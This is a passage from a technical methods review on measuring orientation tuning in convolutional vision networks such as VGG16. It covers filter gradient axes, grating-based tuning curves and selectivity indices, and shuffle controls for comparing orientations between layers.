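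Suppose a filter has three gradient vectors, (1, 0.1), (1, 0) and (1, −0.1). All three point almost exactly to the right, so the dominant orientation should be 0°. But covariance measures spread around the mean, which here is (1, 0). Subtracting the mean leaves (0, 0.1), (0, 0) and (0, −0.1), which lie on a vertical line. The leading eigenvector of the covariance matrix is therefore at 90°, the largest possible error in orientation.

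The remedy is to use the second moment about the origin, which means leaving the mean in. The squares then add up to 3 horizontally and 0.02 vertically, the products cancel, and the axis is at 0°. The worked example with four kernels gave the same result either way only because its vectors had a mean of zero. In general, writing $\mathbf g_k$ for the gradient vector of kernel $k$, $n$ for the number of kernels, $\bar{\mathbf g}$ for the mean vector and $C$ for the covariance matrix (with division by $n$),

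$$\frac1n\sum_k \mathbf g_k \mathbf g_k^{\mathsf T} = C + \bar{\mathbf g}\,\bar{\mathbf g}^{\mathsf T}.$$

The extra term is small for a balanced bipolar filter and large for a filter whose kernels all point the same way. The risk of error is therefore greatest for first-layer filters, though it varies among them. The error is smaller when the three kernels differ more in strength than in angle, because the tips of their vectors then spread in a direction closer to the correct axis. For example, with vectors (1.2, 0.1), (1, 0) and (0.8, −0.1), the covariance gives 27°, while the second moment gives about 1°.

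The thesis writes its matrix with variances and covariances, which subtract the mean by definition. Anyone using its first-layer orientations should check whether the released code does the same. The answer affects the plots that colour first-layer kernels by dominant orientation and the comparison between layers 1 and 2, which uses the same angles. It does not affect the observation that most first-layer colour kernels point the same way, which the positions of the points show directly.

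Standard covariance functions usually subtract the mean. Adding the negative of every vector to the list before calling the function makes the mean zero, so the axis matches that of the second moment.

### Which filters to keep

Frija-Altarac uses only the 10% of filters with the largest norms in each layer throughout the analysis of trained networks, not just for the symmetry counts. A filter's norm is the square root of the sum of its squared weights. This leaves about six filters in a layer of 64 and 51 in a layer of 512. Using the norm to judge which filters matter comes from work on network pruning. However, the description of the cross-layer comparison refers to all filters of all layers, so a replication should report results for both the top 10% and the full set.

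The norm is a questionable basis for ranking filters in both networks. In VGG16, we could multiply one filter's weights and constant by 10 and divide every kernel applied to its output by 10. ReLU and max-pooling preserve the scaling, so the network would compute the same function, but the filter would move up the ranking. Multiplying a filter's norm by the combined norm of the kernels applied to its output avoids this problem. In ResNet50, a batch normalisation step after each convolution rescales every channel to a standard spread, which removes almost all of the effect of the filter's norm.

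A filter can also have a large norm because of its symmetric part. In the deep layers, where most of the strongest kernels are symmetric, the top 10% by norm may not be the filters with the strongest gradients. Ranking by gradient length would suit a study of orientation better.

### When a filter counts as oriented

Even a filter whose arrows point equally in all directions has a leading eigenvector. The thesis sets no minimum for how strongly a filter must favour one orientation, and its plots colour even randomly initialised filters by dominant orientation. Requiring a minimum ratio between the two eigenvalues would exclude filters without a clear axis, but the right minimum depends on the number of kernels.

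For kernels with independent, normally distributed weights, we can calculate it exactly. Let $r = (\lambda_1 - \lambda_2)/(\lambda_1 + \lambda_2)$, which is 0 for a round cloud of points and 1 for a perfect line. If the arrow lengths are gradient lengths and the eigenvalues come from the second moment about the origin, the probability that a random filter with $n$ kernels exceeds a given value of $r$ is

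$$P(R > r) = (1 - r^2)^{(n-1)/2}.$$

The eigenvalue-ratio cut-off that excludes 95% of random filters is about 1.24 for filters with 512 kernels and 1.9 for those with 64, but 78 for first-layer filters, which have only three. Half of random first-layer filters have a ratio above 5.8. A single cut-off of 2, for example, would reject many clearly oriented deep filters and accept most random first-layer ones.

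In trained filters, a few kernels are often much larger than the rest, which makes chance alignment more likely than the formula implies. A more realistic baseline can be computed by keeping the length of every vector, drawing new angles at random and recomputing the ratio many times. Even if a ratio passes this test, the error from subtracting the mean can still be present. In the example with three vectors pointing right, one eigenvalue of the covariance is zero, so the ratio is infinite even though the axis is 90° off.

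### How much each kernel counts

Both the covariance and the second moment weight each kernel's gradient by its squared length. Suppose one kernel has a gradient of length 10 at 0° and 99 others have gradients of length 1 at 90°. The squared lengths total 100 horizontally and 99 vertically, so the single large kernel determines the axis. If gradients were weighted by length instead, the totals would be 10 and 99, and the axis would turn by 90°.

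The thesis weights kernels by squared length to find the dominant orientation, but in the cross-layer histograms it weights each kernel by its antisymmetric magnitude relative to the other kernels in its filter. Squared length is reasonable if large weights have most of the effect on the output, though a large kernel has little effect if its input channel is rarely active. A quick check is to compute the axis with both weightings. If a filter's axis changes a lot between them, the filter doesn't have a reliable dominant orientation.

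### What the axis means in a deep layer

In the first layer, where the inputs are pixels, the dominant orientation indicates which edges the filter detects. In deeper layers, it describes how the filter arranges its input features in space. The unit's preferred orientation, the angle in the image that activates it most strongly, also depends on what those features are and how heavily each is weighted.

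A filter's dominant orientation can differ greatly from the orientation of the edges it responds to. Filter B, from the earlier example with channels V and H, has a gradient only in its kernel on V. That gradient points straight up, so the filter's dominant orientation is 90°. In a first-layer filter, this would indicate a response to horizontal edges, but filter B responds only to vertical ones.

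### Composed weights

One way to relate a deeper filter to the image is to combine its weights with those of earlier layers. Without ReLU, two successive convolutions would equal a single convolution with larger kernels, so two 3×3 layers would give one 5×5 kernel for each colour. Frija-Altarac mentions the related "expanded weights" of Voss and colleagues, which approximate the cumulative effect of a filter at a given depth.

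A simpler version, the "virtual filter", appears in the work of Kobayashi and Shouno (2020), in *Interpretation of ResNet by Visualization of Preferred Stimulus in Receptive Fields*. They took the method from earlier work on the second layer of VGG and applied it to ResNet34, where they report stronger connections between similar filters. For each kernel in the later layer, the method keeps only the weight with the largest absolute value. It then multiplies each first-layer filter by the weight for its channel and adds up the results:

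$$\tilde K_{qj} = \sum_i w_{ij}\, K^{(1)}_{qi},$$

where $K^{(1)}_{qi}$ is the kernel with which first-layer filter $i$ reads colour $q$, and $w_{ij}$ is the largest weight in the kernel with which filter $j$ reads channel $i$.

For filter B, suppose the image is grey, V comes from a filter with three rows of (−1, 0, 1), and H comes from one with rows (1, 1, 1), (0, 0, 0), (−1, −1, −1). The largest weight on V is 3 and every weight on H is −1, so the virtual filter is three times V's filter minus H's filter, with rows (−4, −1, 2), (−3, 0, 3), (−2, 1, 4). Its gradient angle is −18°, which is much closer than filter B's dominant orientation of 90° to the 0° of a filter for vertical edges.

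The remaining 18° comes from ignoring ReLU. The filter behind H detects edges that are bright above and dark below. Without ReLU, an edge that is dark above and bright below would make H negative, and the weight of −1 would turn this into excitation, so the virtual filter responds positively to such edges. In the real network, H cannot fall below zero, so the same edge has no effect on filter B.

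Ignoring ReLU can also make a strongly tuned unit appear to have no tuning. Suppose a unit gives equal positive weight to two first-layer filters that are exact negatives of each other, one for vertical edges that are dark on the left and one for vertical edges that are dark on the right. The composed weights cancel to zero. But after ReLU, each filter contributes only when its own kind of edge appears, so the unit responds to both kinds, as a complex cell does.

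Kobayashi and Shouno call the virtual filter approximate because of the nonlinear steps between layers. Keeping a single weight per kernel also discards the arrangement of weights within the kernel, which is what spatial alignment measures, so a virtual filter is better evidence of like-to-like weighting than of alignment. In a purely antisymmetric edge kernel, such as three rows of (−1, 0, 1), the largest positive and negative weights are equally strong, so a tiny change in one weight can change which is kept and reverse the sign of that channel's whole contribution.

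The larger composed kernels preserve the arrangement and avoid the arbitrary sign, but they still omit ReLU, which matters more with each added layer. They are most useful for the second or third layer of VGG16. In later layers, finding a unit's preferred angle requires showing it images and recording its responses.

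## Measuring preferred orientation from a unit's responses

The direct way to find a unit's preferred orientation is to show the network striped patterns at many angles and record how strongly the unit responds to each. This works at any depth and needs no simplifying assumption about ReLU. But the result depends on the patterns, and a well-tuned unit can appear to have no preference if the stripes are too wide.

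### From gratings to a tuning curve

The standard test pattern is a grating, a set of parallel stripes whose brightness follows a sine wave. It has an angle, a spatial frequency (the number of stripe pairs per pixel) and a phase (the position of the stripes). Mohan, Naganoor and colleagues (2026) give a thorough recent version of the procedure in *IRIS*. They applied it to vision transformers, which split an image into patches and combine information from all the patches starting in the first layer, but most of the procedure also applies to convolutional networks. They showed each network 720 gratings, covering every combination of 36 angles, five frequencies and four phases.

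The responses at different phases need to be combined into one value per angle. Averaging them works after ReLU, but before ReLU the positive and negative responses cancel. Mohan and colleagues instead take the root mean square over the four phases, which for a linear unit gives the same value wherever the stripes fall. *End-to-end topographic networks as models of cortical map formation* keeps the largest response over all phases. This requires more phases, since with four the largest response can be up to 29% below the true maximum.

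The units in a channel share one filter, so researchers can average the responses over the whole channel or record a single unit near the centre. A unit's tuning curve is its response at each angle.

### Preferred angle, selectivity and width

Let $R_k$ be the response to stripes at angle $\theta_k$, with the angles evenly spaced over 180°. The preferred orientation and the selectivity index $L$ both come from one sum:

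$$Z = \sum_k R_k\, e^{2i\theta_k}, \qquad \theta_{\text{pref}} = \tfrac12 \arg Z, \qquad L = \frac{|Z|}{\sum_k R_k}.$$

To find a unit's preferred orientation, represent its response to each stripe angle as a vector whose length is the response and whose direction is twice the angle. The preferred orientation is half the angle of the vectors' sum. Doubling the angles accounts for stripes looking the same after a 180° rotation, so equal responses at 10° and 170° average to 0° instead of 90°. The length of the sum divided by the total response, $L$, measures selectivity. It is 1 if the unit responds to a single angle and 0 if it responds equally to all of them.

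Suppose a unit's responses at 0°, 45°, 90° and 135° are 0, 7, 8 and 1. The doubled angles are 0°, 90°, 180° and 270°, so the horizontal part of $Z$ is 0 − 8 = −8 and the vertical part is 7 − 1 = 6. The length of $Z$ is 10 and the responses total 16, which gives $L$ ≈ 0.63. $Z$ points at 143°, so the preferred orientation is half that, about 72°. The ratio $r$, which measures how strongly a filter's kernels favour one axis, is calculated in the same way as $L$, with squared gradient lengths in place of responses.

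An older index compares only the responses at the preferred angle and the angle perpendicular to it. For this unit it is (8 − 0)/8 = 1, which suggests perfect selectivity even though the unit responds almost as strongly at 45°. Mazurek, Kager and Van Hooser (2014), in *Robust quantification of orientation selectivity and direction selectivity*, compared the two indices on simulated neurons with noisy responses. For neurons with no selectivity, the older index reached about 0.5, while $L$ stayed close to zero. A trained network has no such noise, but an irregular tuning curve can inflate the older index in the same way.

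A weakness of $L$ is that a constant background in the responses lowers it. If the responses in the example were 100, 107, 108 and 101, $L$ would be 0.02, but subtracting 100 from each would bring it back to 0.63. Mohan and colleagues subtract the lowest response from each curve before computing $L$, because activations in a transformer can be negative. ReLU outputs are never negative, so it is better to leave their curves unchanged.

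The same problem affects their significance test. They shuffle the angle labels many times and count a unit as selective if fewer than 5% of the shuffled curves have an index at least as high as the real curve's. The test correctly allows for having picked the best of five frequencies. But shuffling also destroys the smoothness of the curve, so a unit whose response varies smoothly by only 0.1% would pass. The count of selective units is more informative when reported with the size of the variation.

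$L$ mixes how strongly a unit prefers an angle with how narrow its peak is. To measure width separately, Mohan and colleagues fit a bell-shaped curve that repeats every 180°,

$$R(\theta) = b + A\,e^{\kappa(\cos 2(\theta-\theta_{\text{pref}})-1)}, \qquad \text{half-width} = \tfrac12 \arccos\!\Big(1 - \frac{\ln 2}{\kappa}\Big).$$

The half-width is how far the stripes must turn from the preferred angle before the response above the baseline $b$ falls by half. It is about 25° for κ = 2. The formula works down to κ = ½ ln 2, or about 0.35. Mohan and colleagues put the limit at twice that value and assign a half-width of 90° to any unit below it, which overstates the width of some broadly tuned units.

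Angle conventions also vary. If we measure stripe angles counterclockwise from horizontal, vertical stripes are at 90°. Mohan and colleagues record the direction across the stripes, so vertical stripes are at 0° and the angle matches the gradient angle without conversion. Image software often counts rows downward, which reverses the direction of rotation. Running the whole procedure on a hand-made diagonal kernel will expose a mistake in either convention.

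### Stripes that are too wide

Take the kernel from the earlier worked example, with rows (1, 2, 3), (0, 1, 2), (−1, 0, 1) and a gradient angle of 45°. We can calculate its largest response over all phases to a grating whose brightness varies along the gradient, and to one at right angles:

| Spatial frequency | Width of one stripe pair | Along the gradient | Across the gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
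| 0.025 cycles per pixel | 40 pixels | 9.02 | 8.93 |
| 0.25 cycles per pixel | 4 pixels | 7.65 | 3.56 |

With wide stripes, all nine pixels under the kernel have nearly the same brightness, so the response comes almost entirely from the sum of the weights, and the responses at the two angles differ by only 1%. With narrow stripes, the response at the better angle is more than twice the response at the other.

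In *How biological attention mechanisms improve task performance in a large-scale visual system model*, Lindsay and Miller (2018) measured orientation tuning in all 13 convolutional layers of VGG16. They averaged each channel's responses to coloured gratings at nine angles and found the strongest tuning in the middle layers. All the gratings had a frequency of 0.025 cycles per pixel, or 40 pixels per cycle. A full cycle fits inside a unit's receptive field only from the seventh convolutional layer onwards, so the weaker tuning in the early layers may partly reflect the choice of grating frequency.

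The remedy is to test several frequencies and choose one for each unit. *Beyond ℓ1 sparse coding in V1* chooses the frequency of the grating that gives the strongest response. *Improved modeling of human vision by incorporating robustness to blur* averages responses over angles and phases and chooses the frequency with the highest mean, which could miss the best frequency of a narrowly tuned unit. Mohan and colleagues choose the frequency with the highest selectivity index, but the unit may barely respond at that frequency. Choosing the frequency that gives the strongest response seems safest.

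### Training VGG16 on rotated images

Vertical and horizontal edges are the most common in photographs, and people and many animals distinguish small changes of angle best near those two orientations. In *Biased orientation representations can be explained by experience with nonuniform training set statistics*, Henderson and Serences (2021) tested whether training images alone could produce this bias in VGG16. They trained four networks on upright ImageNet photographs, four on photographs rotated 22.5° counterclockwise and four on photographs rotated 45°. They applied a soft circular mask to remove the images' vertical and horizontal borders, and left out the usual random mirror flips, which would have tilted half the 22.5° images the other way. For comparison, they also measured a pretrained VGG16 and four networks with random weights.

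Their main test patterns were not gratings. They took photographs, kept only the content within a narrow band of orientations and randomised the phase, which left textures with one dominant angle and a range of spatial frequencies. There were 48 images for each of 180 angles, in each of four sets. The variation among images at the same angle let them calculate Fisher information, a measure of how well a layer can distinguish nearby angles:

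$$I(\theta) = \sum_i \frac{f_i'(\theta)^2}{v_i(\theta)},$$

where $f_i$ is the tuning curve of unit $i$ and $v_i$ is the variance of its responses at that angle. A unit contributes most where its curve is steep and nothing at its peak, where the slope is zero.

In the networks trained on rotated images, the orientations with the best discrimination rotated too:

| Training images | Best discrimination | Layers with more bias than random networks |
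|---|---|---|
| Upright | near vertical and horizontal | first pooling step, and everything from the fifth convolution on |
| Rotated 22.5° | near those axes turned by 22.5° | everything from the second pooling step on, except the seventh convolution |
| Rotated 45° | near the two diagonals | everything from the fifth convolution on |

The preferred orientations of single units shifted in the same way. After training on upright images, more units preferred vertical or horizontal than any other angle, and these units also tended to have the narrowest tuning. In the networks trained on rotated images, both patterns moved to the angles that the rotation had made common. Because the shifted biases were about as strong as the bias from upright training, the square pixel grid cannot be the main cause. The random networks had a weak bias towards vertical and horizontal in their deepest layers, but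 it was about a fifth as strong, and they had no excess of units preferring those angles.

In the deep layers, discrimination was best about 5° to either side of the most common angles and dipped at the angles themselves. Henderson and Serences attribute this to units narrowly tuned to those angles, whose tuning curves are flat at the peak and steep on both sides. They suggest that such units are better at detecting common orientations than at measuring them precisely, and that detection may be enough for recognising objects. The bias was already clear after 50,000 of 400,000 training steps, when the peaks lay up to 15° from vertical and horizontal. By the usual measure, it was strongest at around 100,000 steps.

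These results leave out many units. In the earliest layers, about 35% of units gave no response or a constant one, mostly because their receptive fields lay outside the circular patch. A silent unit's index is 0/0, which is undefined, so silent units should be counted separately from untuned ones. The bell curve also fit about 30% of all units too poorly to use, so the excess at common angles applies only to units with a reasonably clear single peak.

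### Does the bias grow with depth?

In the pretrained network, the bias in discrimination was close to zero in the first few layers and then increased steadily. But when Henderson and Serences repeated the test with gratings of 0.25 cycles per pixel, many units in the first layer already preferred vertical or horizontal, and this proportion changed little with depth. They suggest that the first test missed the bias in layers with small receptive fields because the filtered photographs contain mostly low frequencies. The table of responses above shows how easily this can happen.

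Two other studies, which used striped patterns, did find growth with depth. Henderson and Serences (2019), in *Orientation representations in convolutional neural networks are more discriminable around the cardinal axes*, measured the distance between a layer's responses to gratings whose orientations differed by 1° in NASNet and Inception-V3. This distance peaked at vertical and horizontal, and the peaks were weakest in the earliest layers and clearest at the highest spatial frequencies. Benjamin, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient neural codes naturally emerge through gradient descent learning*, used small striped patches and found the same trend in VGG16, ResNet18 and vision transformers.

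The findings may be compatible because they concern different quantities. The 2021 grating test counted how many units prefer each angle, while the studies that found growth measured how much a whole layer's response changes when the angle changes. Narrower tuning or stronger responses near vertical and horizontal would increase the change in the layer's response without altering the number of units that prefer each angle.

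Benjamin and colleagues also found that architecture contributes to the bias. Their networks trained on images rotated by 45° became more sensitive to diagonals but kept some of their extra sensitivity to vertical and horizontal. They traced this remainder to pooling over overlapping patches, as in AlexNet. VGG16's pooling patches do not overlap, which may be why Henderson and Serences saw the bias move completely.

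In studies of wiring, the bias makes units more likely to agree by chance, and the average difference between their preferred orientations may not show this. If half the units in each of two layers prefer vertical and half prefer horizontal, random pairs differ by 45° on average, the same as if all angles were equally common. But half of those pairs match perfectly, whereas only 11% would be within 10° of each other if the angles were evenly spread. A comparison of preferred orientations should therefore include the whole distribution of differences, alongside the same distribution after a shuffle.

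### Tuning in deeper layers

Lindsay and Miller's study tests more directly whether tuning carries over between layers. They increased the activity of channels that prefer a chosen orientation, decreased that of channels that do not, and recorded the effect on later layers. If like-to-like weighting were strong, later channels that prefer the same orientation should have gained the most. Instead, the relation between a channel's preference and its gain weakened as the change passed through the network. This counts against strong like-to-like weighting in VGG16, at least for channels sorted by their responses to wide stripes, though a weak bias is still possible.

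In vision transformers, Mohan and colleagues found that orientation-selective units were most common in the early and middle layers. Deeper layers usually had fewer, with broader tuning, although the pattern depended strongly on the training method. In a network trained to reconstruct hidden parts of images, selectivity continued much further into the deep layers. The selective units typically had tuning half-widths between 15° and 40°, similar to those of neurons in primary visual cortex.

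A unit in a deep layer can have a low index and still be selective for orientation. A unit with responses 8, 0, 8 and 0 at 0°, 45°, 90° and 135° has $L$ = 0 because its two peaks cancel in the doubled-angle sum. Multiplying the angles by four instead of two gives an index of 1 and shows the unit's preference for two perpendicular orientations. Doing this reliably requires more than four angles.

In *Why Are Deep Representations Good Perceptual Quality Features?*, Tariq, Tursun and colleagues (2018) defined a score for VGG16 channels that does register such units. The score is the sum of the squared differences between the peak response and the response at each angle. The two-peaked unit scores 128 and the earlier example 114. Doubling every response quadruples the score, and the scale of a VGG16 channel is arbitrary, so the score should be divided by the squared peak before comparing channels.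 Tariq and colleagues also used a single grating frequency, so a channel may score low only because it responds most strongly to wider or narrower stripes.

Multiple peaks are common when the stimulus is an object. In *Similarities and differences between stimulus tuning in the inferotemporal visual cortex and convolutional networks*, Tripp (2016) recorded responses from the three fully connected layers at the end of AlexNet and VGG16 while turning a scooter, a human head and a wire shape about a vertical axis. Most tuning curves were broad and had several peaks, whereas neurons in the corresponding area of monkey cortex usually have one peak. Some AlexNet units had two narrow peaks for opposite views, which Tripp tentatively attributes to mirrored images in training. Turning an object this way also changes its visible shape, but Tripp found several peaks in most curves from AlexNet's second-last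 layer even when rotating pictures of a staple, a shoe, a car and a banana within the image plane.

Objects generally need to be rotated through a full 360°, as do the curves that drive curve detectors, because a half turn changes the picture. Gratings cannot show whether a unit responds differently after a half turn, since the turn only shifts their phase. When light-dark edges are shown over 360°, a unit that responds only when the dark side is on the left has one peak, and a unit that responds with the dark side on either side has two. *Beyond topography* (2025) separates these cases by splitting each unit's responses over 360° into regular cycles. One cycle indicates a preferred direction, and two indicate a preferred orientation. The stimulus in that study was a wedge shown at 36 positions around a circle, so a unit could also have a single cycle because its receptive field lies to one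 side of the centre.

Simple edges and gratings are poor stimuli for many deep units. A unit that detects a boundary between fur and grass may barely respond to stripes, and its preferred angle for stripes may differ from its preferred angle for that boundary. A better test is to find the photographs that activate the unit most strongly, rotate them in small steps and record the responses. If the unit responds most strongly at the same angle across many such photographs, the preference is unlikely to come from one object's shape.

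### When weights and responses should agree

In the first layer, a filter whose three colour kernels share a strong gradient should prefer edges at right angles to that gradient, provided the grating's stripes are narrow enough. This does not apply to bar-shaped kernels, which have no gradient angle to compare with the preferred orientation. Filters for boundaries between yellow and blue are also an exception. Their gradients can cancel on a grey grating, so they need coloured stripes.

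From the second layer on, whether the two measures agree depends on what the input channels carry. If they carry features without an orientation, such as brightness or a texture, a gradient across them detects an edge at right angles to the gradient, as in the first layer. If the channels are oriented, the two measures agree when the filter's kernels are spatially aligned and give the most positive weight to channels that share the filter's orientation. The measures disagree for filter B because its kernels are not spatially aligned.

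The two angles may often disagree in VGG16's deep layers. In Frija-Altarac's plots of the strongest deep filters, the gradients lie mostly along the vertical axis, which would predict a preference for horizontal edges. Henderson and Serences found an excess of units preferring vertical as well as horizontal in the tenth convolutional layer and the first fully connected layer. The two studies examined different filters, which could explain the mismatch. Measuring both angles for every filter in one deep layer would show how often they disagree.

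## Comparing orientations between consecutive layers of VGG16

Once every kernel has a gradient angle and every filter has a dominant orientation, we can check whether the two match from one layer to the next. Frija-Altarac compared them across all twelve pairs of consecutive convolutional layers in VGG16. In every pair, kernels tended to have the same axis as the filter whose output they take as input. But two unrelated layers would show the same pattern if most of their filters shared one axis, as most of the strongest filters near the end of VGG16 do. The thesis's only control is a randomly initialised network, which has no shared axis, so we cannot yet tell whether kernels match their particular input filters or whether both just follow the axis common to most filters.

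### From two angles to a histogram

For each pair of layers, the measurement has four steps:

1. Find the dominant orientation of each filter $i$ in the earlier layer.
2. Find the gradient angle of every kernel in the later layer that reads channel $i$, the output of that filter.
3. Subtract the dominant orientation from the gradient angle, and express the difference as an angle between −180° and 180°.
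4. Add the difference to a histogram, weighted by the magnitude of the kernel's antisymmetric part relative to the other kernels in its own filter.

Take the filter from the earlier example with four kernels, whose dominant orientation is 11°, and suppose that three kernels in the next layer read its output:

| Gradient angle | Difference from 11° | Relative magnitude | Contribution to the histogram |
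|---|---|---|---|
| 20° | 9° | 1.0 | 1.0 near 0° |
| −160° | −171° | 0.8 | 0.8 near −180° |
| 95° | 84° | 0.1 | 0.1 near 90° |

The kernels at 20° and −160° point in opposite directions, but both are only 9° from the filter's axis, so both are well aligned. The kernel at 95° is almost perpendicular to the axis, but it is too weak to have much effect.

The thesis leaves open some details that anyone repeating the measurement must settle. It calls the later angle the dominant orientation of the "receiving channel", which could mean a single angle for all the kernels applied to channel $i$. It more likely means the gradient angle of each kernel, since the thesis weights each kernel separately.

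The thesis also gives no formula for the relative magnitude. It could be each kernel's magnitude divided by the largest or the average magnitude in its filter. It can't be each kernel's share of its filter's total, because the shares in the last layer would then add up to 512, and the vertical axis of that layer's histogram runs to 2,500.

The vertical axes also suggest that the comparison covers many more filters than the strongest 10% used elsewhere in the thesis, and perhaps all of them. The strongest 10% would be six filters in each of layers 1 and 2, with only 36 kernels connecting them, too few for a histogram whose vertical axis goes up to 40.

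The weights use the whole antisymmetric part instead of the gradient length, so bar-shaped kernels tend to add weight at random orientation differences. This raises the peaks and troughs by similar amounts and makes the pattern look weaker than it is.

### What the histograms show

In the randomly initialised network, the histogram is flat. After training, all twelve histograms have peaks at 0° and ±180° and troughs at ±90°, with a roughly cosine-shaped curve in between. The main text of the thesis shows the pairs 1→2 and 10→11, and an appendix shows all twelve. The pair 1→2 compares filters in layer 1 with the kernels in layer 2 that are applied to their outputs. Frija-Altarac points out that the curve resembles the loss of signal when one gradient kernel follows another at a different angle.

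The pair 10→11 is one of four with max pooling in between, but pooling doesn't rotate the channels, so the angles remain comparable.

The thesis describes the association as strong but does not quantify its size, for example with a peak-to-trough ratio, or estimate its uncertainty. Frija-Altarac and Toews do not include the comparison in their companion paper, so the thesis is the only source for the result.

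### Alignment without polarity

The histograms measure spatial alignment, not like-to-like weighting, because each count is weighted by magnitude, whether the kernel excites or inhibits. The thesis's description of kernels as "suppressing activations from orthogonally oriented filters" goes beyond what the histograms measure. For example, a filter whose other kernels have left-to-right gradients could include a kernel of nine equal positive weights that reads a channel of horizontal edges. Horizontal edges would strongly excite the unit through this kernel, but the kernel has no antisymmetric part, so it would add nothing to the histogram. Such cases matter most in the deep layers, where most of the strongest kernels are symmetric.

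The histograms also can't show polarity, which is whether a kernel's gradient points the same way as the earlier filter's or the opposite way. A dominant orientation is an axis, and software picks one of its two ends arbitrarily. If the software had returned −169° instead of 11° in the example, the difference for the kernel at 20° would have been near −180° and the difference for the kernel at −160° near 0°. The peaks at 0° and ±180° are therefore a single peak, and their relative heights have no meaning. Plotting the differences from −90° to 90° would lose no information.

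Polarity matters for the thesis's wider theory, in which a series of gradients in the same direction moves activity steadily across the map, while alternating directions move it back and forth. The histograms fit both equally well.

The average gradient of strongly oriented filters in layer 1 usually has a clear direction. Comparing that direction with the kernels in layer 2 would show whether the two usually have the same or opposite polarity. The bipolar filters of later layers have no single direction to compare.

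A weighted histogram can have a peak because more kernels lie along the earlier filter's axis than across it, or because the kernels along it are steeper. Many trained filters have most of their kernels on one axis, so they do not adjust each kernel's angle to its input, but they can still place their steepest kernels on inputs that share their axis. Plotting the histogram with and without the weights would show how much of the peak comes from the kernels' steepness.

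### Matches by chance

The histogram for the random network had to be flat, because random kernels point in all directions equally often. Training can produce peaks by matching kernels to the filters whose outputs they take as input, or by making one axis more common throughout both layers.

Suppose 60% of the filters in the earlier layer have a vertical axis and the rest are spread evenly over all angles. Suppose the kernels in the later layer have the same mix of angles, but each kernel's angle is independent of the filter it reads. The kernel and the filter are both vertical, and so match exactly, in 0.6 × 0.6 = 36% of pairs. In the other 64%, at least one of the two has a random angle, so the probability that they are within 15° of each other is 30/180, or one in six. About 47% of all pairs (0.36 + 0.64/6) therefore match to within 15°, compared with 17% if both layers had evenly spread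 angles.

In a second network, all angles are equally common in both layers, but 36% of the kernels lie exactly along the axis of the filter they read, and the others are random. Again, 47% of pairs are within 15° of each other. The two networks have identical histograms at every angle, although only the second has any relation between kernels and their inputs.

A shared axis can also reproduce the cosine shape. Let the angles in both layers have a density proportional to $1 + \cos 2(\theta - 90°)$, which is highest at vertical and falls to zero at horizontal. The differences $\delta$ between unrelated pairs then have a density proportional to

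$$1 + \tfrac12 \cos 2\delta.$$

This curve has peaks at 0° and ±180° that are three times as high as its troughs at ±90°, without any matching at all.

An equal preference for vertical and horizontal, like the one in many units' preferred orientations, would also produce histogram peaks at ±90°, because unrelated pairs would be perpendicular as often as parallel. The troughs at ±90° in the thesis therefore point to matched wiring, an excess of one axis, or both.

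The same kind of coincidence occurs in a simpler model, a one-dimensional network that Shukla and Toews describe in their 2026 follow-up. Each layer in this model independently applies a gradient to the left or right. They suggest estimating the probability of each direction from its frequency in a trained network. If 80% of the gradients point right, two consecutive layers in the model agree 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of the time, even though their directions are independent.

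### The shuffle control

A shuffle control randomly permutes the dominant orientations of the earlier filters among the channels. The average histogram over many shuffles shows how much alignment arises just because both layers favor the same axis. Only alignment beyond that is evidence that the orientations are matched channel by channel.

To compare the real network with its shuffles, it helps to reduce each histogram to one number. Let $\theta_{ij}$ be the gradient angle of the kernel with which filter $j$ reads channel $i$, let $w_{ij}$ be its weight in the histogram, and let $\hat\theta_i$ be the dominant orientation of the earlier filter $i$. The alignment index is

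$$S = \frac{\sum_{i,j} w_{ij}\cos 2(\theta_{ij} - \hat\theta_i)}{\sum_{i,j} w_{ij}}.$$

$S$ is 1 if every kernel lies along the axis of the filter it reads, −1 if every kernel is perpendicular to it, and 0 if there is no tendency either way. Doubling the difference makes opposite directions count as the same. For the three kernels in the first table, $S$ ≈ 0.85.

The average of $S$ over all possible shuffles has a simple formula. Represent each earlier filter by an arrow of length 1 at twice its dominant orientation, and average the arrows. Call the length of the average $R_f$ and half its angle $\mu_f$. Do the same for the gradient angles of the later kernels, using the weights $w_{ij}$, to get $R_k$ and $\mu_k$. Then

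$$\bar S_{\text{shuffled}} = R_f\, R_k \cos 2(\mu_f - \mu_k).$$

Each $R$ measures how strongly a layer favours one axis. If either is zero, chance alignment averages zero too.

For example, suppose four filters have axes of 90°, 90°, 90° and 0°. Each filter's output goes to one kernel, the kernels are weighted equally, and their gradient angles are 90°, −90°, 90° and 180°. All four kernels are parallel to their filters, so $S$ = 1. In both layers, three of the doubled angles point left and one points right, so $R_f$ and $R_k$ are both 0.5 and the shuffled average is 0.25. Counting the shuffles gives the same average. On average, one in four shuffles assigns the horizontal axis to the horizontal kernel, which makes $S$ = 1. The others produce two matches and two mismatches, which makes $S$ = 0.

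Applied to the larger examples, the shuffle separates the two networks whose histograms were identical:

| Network | Pairs within 15° | $S$ | Pairs within 15°, shuffled | $S$, shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Angles evenly spread, layers unrelated | 17% | 0 | 17% | 0 |
| 60% vertical in both layers, layers unrelated | 47% | 0.36 | 47% | 0.36 |
| Angles evenly spread, 36% of kernels follow their input | 47% | 0.36 | 17% | 0 |

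The thesis does not report a shuffle control for any pair of layers. Its linked code repository may contain one, and adding one takes only a few lines of code. Comparing layers 11 and 13 of VGG16 is another quick check, and it needs no random numbers. Layers 11, 12 and 13 all have 512 filters, and the kernels in layer 13 take input only from layer 12. Pairing them with the filters of layer 11 by channel number is therefore arbitrary, so a clear peak in that histogram would have to come from a shared axis.

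Without a shuffle, the result for layers 1→2 is probably more convincing than the results for the last pairs of layers. First-layer filters usually cover a wide range of edge angles, so $R_f$ should be small and chance alignment weak. The main risk for this pair is that the code may subtract the mean when finding the filters' axes, which could move aligned kernels from the peaks to the troughs.

A shuffle is also less informative when almost all the filters in the earlier layer share an axis. If they all do, every shuffle gives the same histogram as the real network, regardless of how the layers are connected.

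### Weight banding

The last convolutional layers of several well-known networks may be close to that extreme. In *Weight Banding*, Petrov, Voss and colleagues (2021) describe a regular pattern in these layers that they first took for a bug. To display each filter's weights, they used non-negative matrix factorisation, which represents many sets of numbers as mixtures of a few patterns. They reduced the incoming channels to three groups, coloured red, green and blue. The resulting images varied between filters in most layers, but in the last convolutional layer nearly all of them showed horizontal stripes.

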